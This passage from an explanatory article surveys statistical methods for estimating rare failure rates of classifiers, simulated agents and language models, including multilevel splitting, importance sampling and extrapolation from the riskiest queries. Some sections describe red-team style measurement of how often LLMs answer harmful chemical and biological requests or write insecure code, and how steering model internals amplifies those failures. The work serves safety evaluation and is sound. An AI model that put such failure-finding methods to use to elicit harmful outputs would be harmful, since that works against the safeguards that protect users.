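| 3 of 2,447 | 0.123% | 0.025% to 0.358% |

The overlap covers 95% of the first interval and 81% of the second. If the observed rates were the true ones, telling them apart would take about 96,000 injurious snippets per classifier. Only 2.4% of the test snippets were injurious, so people would have to label nearly 4 million snippets to find that many.

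### Labelling only the disagreements

Comparing a new model with an old one takes far fewer labels if both classify the same inputs. When they give the same answer for an input, both are right or both are wrong, so that input adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. People only need to label the inputs on which the models disagree, which include every error that the new model fixed or introduced.

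Two classifiers with error rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000 can disagree on at most 3 inputs in 100,000. In a shared sample of 2.4 million inputs, that means at most 72 labels. If the models have many errors in common, the sample can be smaller too. Suppose the new model fixes 1.2 errors per 100,000 inputs and adds 0.2. The sample size is then about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(\text{fixed} + \text{broken})}{(\text{fixed} - \text{broken})^2}$$

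which gives 1.1 million inputs, of which about 15 need labels.

The saving is smaller when only one kind of error matters. The injury classifiers each rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but not always the same ones, so finding the few missed injuries would mean labeling hundreds of disagreements over harmless snippets. The saving can also disappear when models are compared on confidence. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labels on the disagreements settled every choice based on accuracy but none based on how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because two models can make the same mistake with different confidence. With pretrained image classifiers, an exact choice based on confidence required 68–91% of 10,000 labels.

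Labelling only the inputs on which two models disagree gives the difference between their error rates but not the rates themselves. If both models miss the same kind of harmful message, they agree on it, so nobody looks at it. The developer also needs a million or more unlabelled inputs from actual use.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Random testing spends nearly all its effort on inputs that the classifier handles easily. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s, to concentrate on the difficult ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches zero when the network fails. For an image classifier, this can be the network's highest score for any other label minus its score for the original label. The procedure is:

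1. **Sample.** Draw 10,000 inputs from the distribution, such as copies of one digit with every pixel changed at random within a fixed limit.
2. **Set a threshold.** Choose the level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. **Select.** Discard the other nine tenths and duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. **Spread out.** Move each duplicate by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the distribution or falls below the threshold.
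5. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

The probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each round:

$$P[s(x) \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big[s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big]$$

where $L_k$ is the threshold in round k. If a tenth survive each of eight rounds and 30% fail in the ninth, the estimate is $0.1^8 \times 0.3$, or 3 in a billion. With 1,000 small steps per duplicate, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Random sampling would need over 300 million runs to expect even one failure, and billions for a good estimate.

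Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328, typically in about three seconds per property. Ten billion random samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters.

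If the threshold never reaches zero, the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This doesn't prove that there are no failures. The search can miss a small, isolated pocket of errors if the scores around it don't rise, and an attacker might still find it.

### Using weaker versions as a guide

Some systems either succeed or fail, with no score for how close they came to failing. Uesato and colleagues studied two such simulated agents, one that drives a car and one that keeps a humanoid body standing. They used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of each agent to train a network that predicts the chance of failure, f(x), from a starting condition x. To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions from the usual distribution and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

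To estimate the failure rate, the program picks risky starts more often and gives their failures less weight. This is importance sampling, which relies on the identity

$$P_{x \sim p}[x \in E] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in E]\right]$$

where p is the usual distribution and q is the one the program samples from. The best q is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ when f is accurate. The program then oversamples a start with a predicted risk of 1% ten times as much as one with a predicted risk of 0.01%, and a failure there counts for a tenth as much. Errors in f make the estimate noisier but leave it right on average, provided f is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

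These were the median numbers of runs needed to find a failure, and the numbers needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate, guided search | 750 | 15,000 |

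In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided search picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one, which is reasonable if further training mainly removes failures. If robust training instead replaces old failures with new ones, the weaker versions will direct the search to the wrong places, and with a limited number of runs the estimate will often be too low.

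### Estimating the chance of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied low-probability estimation, the task of estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial distributions of text, such as random Python tokens that end in a colon. For each distribution, they tested estimates of how often a model's top choice for the next token was a particular rare token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities and kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

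One group of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them to correct for the bias this introduces. The other group, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such inputs. Its main method splits the network's internal values on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

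Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton think extrapolation is still worth developing. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which depends on finding failing inputs, while extrapolation could in principle reduce failures that no search can find.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the internal values of the same three models. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero, while the older extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased but more erratic from token to token. It also depends on a formula fitted to the internal values, and a poor fit in the tails caused some large underestimates. The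 older extrapolation method scored best when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily, so a cautious safety team might prefer it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses no samples, but its method works only for untrained networks.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast failures in a large deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A chatbot can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. The researchers measure this probability for every test query, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to the larger number of queries in deployment.

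The trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If p(n) is the probability that the riskiest query in n produces the behaviour, then $-\log(-\log p(n))$ should increase linearly with log n. For example, suppose this probability is $10^{-6}$ for the riskiest query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the riskiest in 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a probability of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

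Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Their method bases each forecast on only ten values, so an unusual test sample can make it inaccurate. A classifier that always gives the same answer to a given input has no such probabilities, though its scores might serve the same purpose.

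Measuring the probability for a single query can require many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74.0% led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries. The researchers altered the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this by importance sampling, which let them estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

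The altered model has to produce the same failures as the original. If it rarely produces some of them, the estimate becomes very noisy or collapses, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift effort to partly written answers that look likely to end in failure.

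### Comparisons before and after training

Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting to track how often a network failed as it went through robust training. They trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, then gave it 100 more passes of certified training against pixel changes of up to 0.1. For each of 50 test digits, they estimated how often random changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 altered the network's answer. The ordinary network was already mostly robust to changes of up to 0.1. Changes of up to 0.2 altered the answer less often as certified training went on. Changes of up to 0.3 altered it less often at first, but more often again after about 20 passes.

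That reversal means some large changes began to cause errors during the later passes, so the network's failure region almost certainly moved. But the comparison is with the network after 20 passes, not with the ordinary one, and it covers only inputs near 50 digits.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a problem closer to a developer's in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They estimated how often a language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote insecure code at different stages of training to write secure code. In one case, a few hundred thousand answers showed that the training had helped. Samples of 2,000 answers from each of the original and fine-tuned models could not show this, because they usually contained no failures.

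ALE gets a similar result more efficiently. It compares the next-token probabilities of two models, one from earlier in training than the other, and exaggerates the difference in the direction of the earlier one until failures are common. A scan that needs no labels determines how much to exaggerate. An automatic judge then labels 1,024 answers at that setting, and ALE extends the trend back to estimate the failure rates of both original models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, and the rarest failures occurred in a few answers per 100,000.

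In one of the misses, the kind of failure changed. The task was to write a function that converts a file from one format to another, and the training taught the model to use a safe file loader. In 150,000 answers from two later stages of training, Reichherzer and colleagues found 13 failures, all of which used the safe loader but failed the security test because they didn't handle the error a malicious file causes. The exaggerated model rarely or never wrote failures of this kind, and for the last stage the estimate was about an eighth of the true rate. The counts don't show whether training created these failures or just left them behind. Either way, reversing the training is a good way to find failures that the training suppressed, but not others.

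This experiment concerns random variation in a model's answers to fixed prompts, not a classifier's errors on varied inputs. Even two accurate failure rates would not show whether a failure region had shrunk or moved.

### Inputs outside the distribution

Every one of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs and relies on a further assumption:

| Method | Inputs covered | Further assumption |
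|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Whatever the test sample represents | Trials are independent |
| Multilevel splitting | A distribution that a program can sample, such as small changes to one image | Scores rise near failures |
| Guided failure search | The simulator's starting conditions | Weaker versions fail in similar ways |
| Low-probability estimation | Text made of independently drawn tokens | A search finds the failures, or internal values fit the assumed pattern |
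| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries | Future queries from the same source as the test queries | The trend continues |
| ALE | The prompts tested | Reversing the training makes the relevant failures common |

If an input has zero probability under the distribution, the classifier's answer on it doesn't affect the true failure rate being estimated. Importance sampling gives a failure on such an input a weight of zero. Two classifiers that differ only on such inputs have the same failure rate under the distribution.

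A known rate can still limit the rate in use if no input becomes too much more common. Let p be the tested distribution and p′ the one in use. Then

$$P_{x \sim p'}[x \in E] \;\le\; M \cdot P_{x \sim p}[x \in E], \qquad M = \max_x \frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}$$

If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as common in use as in the test, a failure rate of 1 in a billion could rise to 1 in a million. If an input occurs in use but never in the tested distribution, this ratio is infinite, and the failure rate in the test puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

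Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in use at least a small probability. This would require extremely accurate estimates. If the wide distribution makes some inputs a million times less common than they are in use, keeping the failure rate in use below 1 in 1,000 would require showing that the rate under the wide distribution was below 1 in a billion. The test would also need a correct label for every generated input. A simulator can detect when a car has crashed, and a small change to a digit usually leaves its label the same. But there is no formula for generating or labeling photographs of objects that nobody thought to collect.
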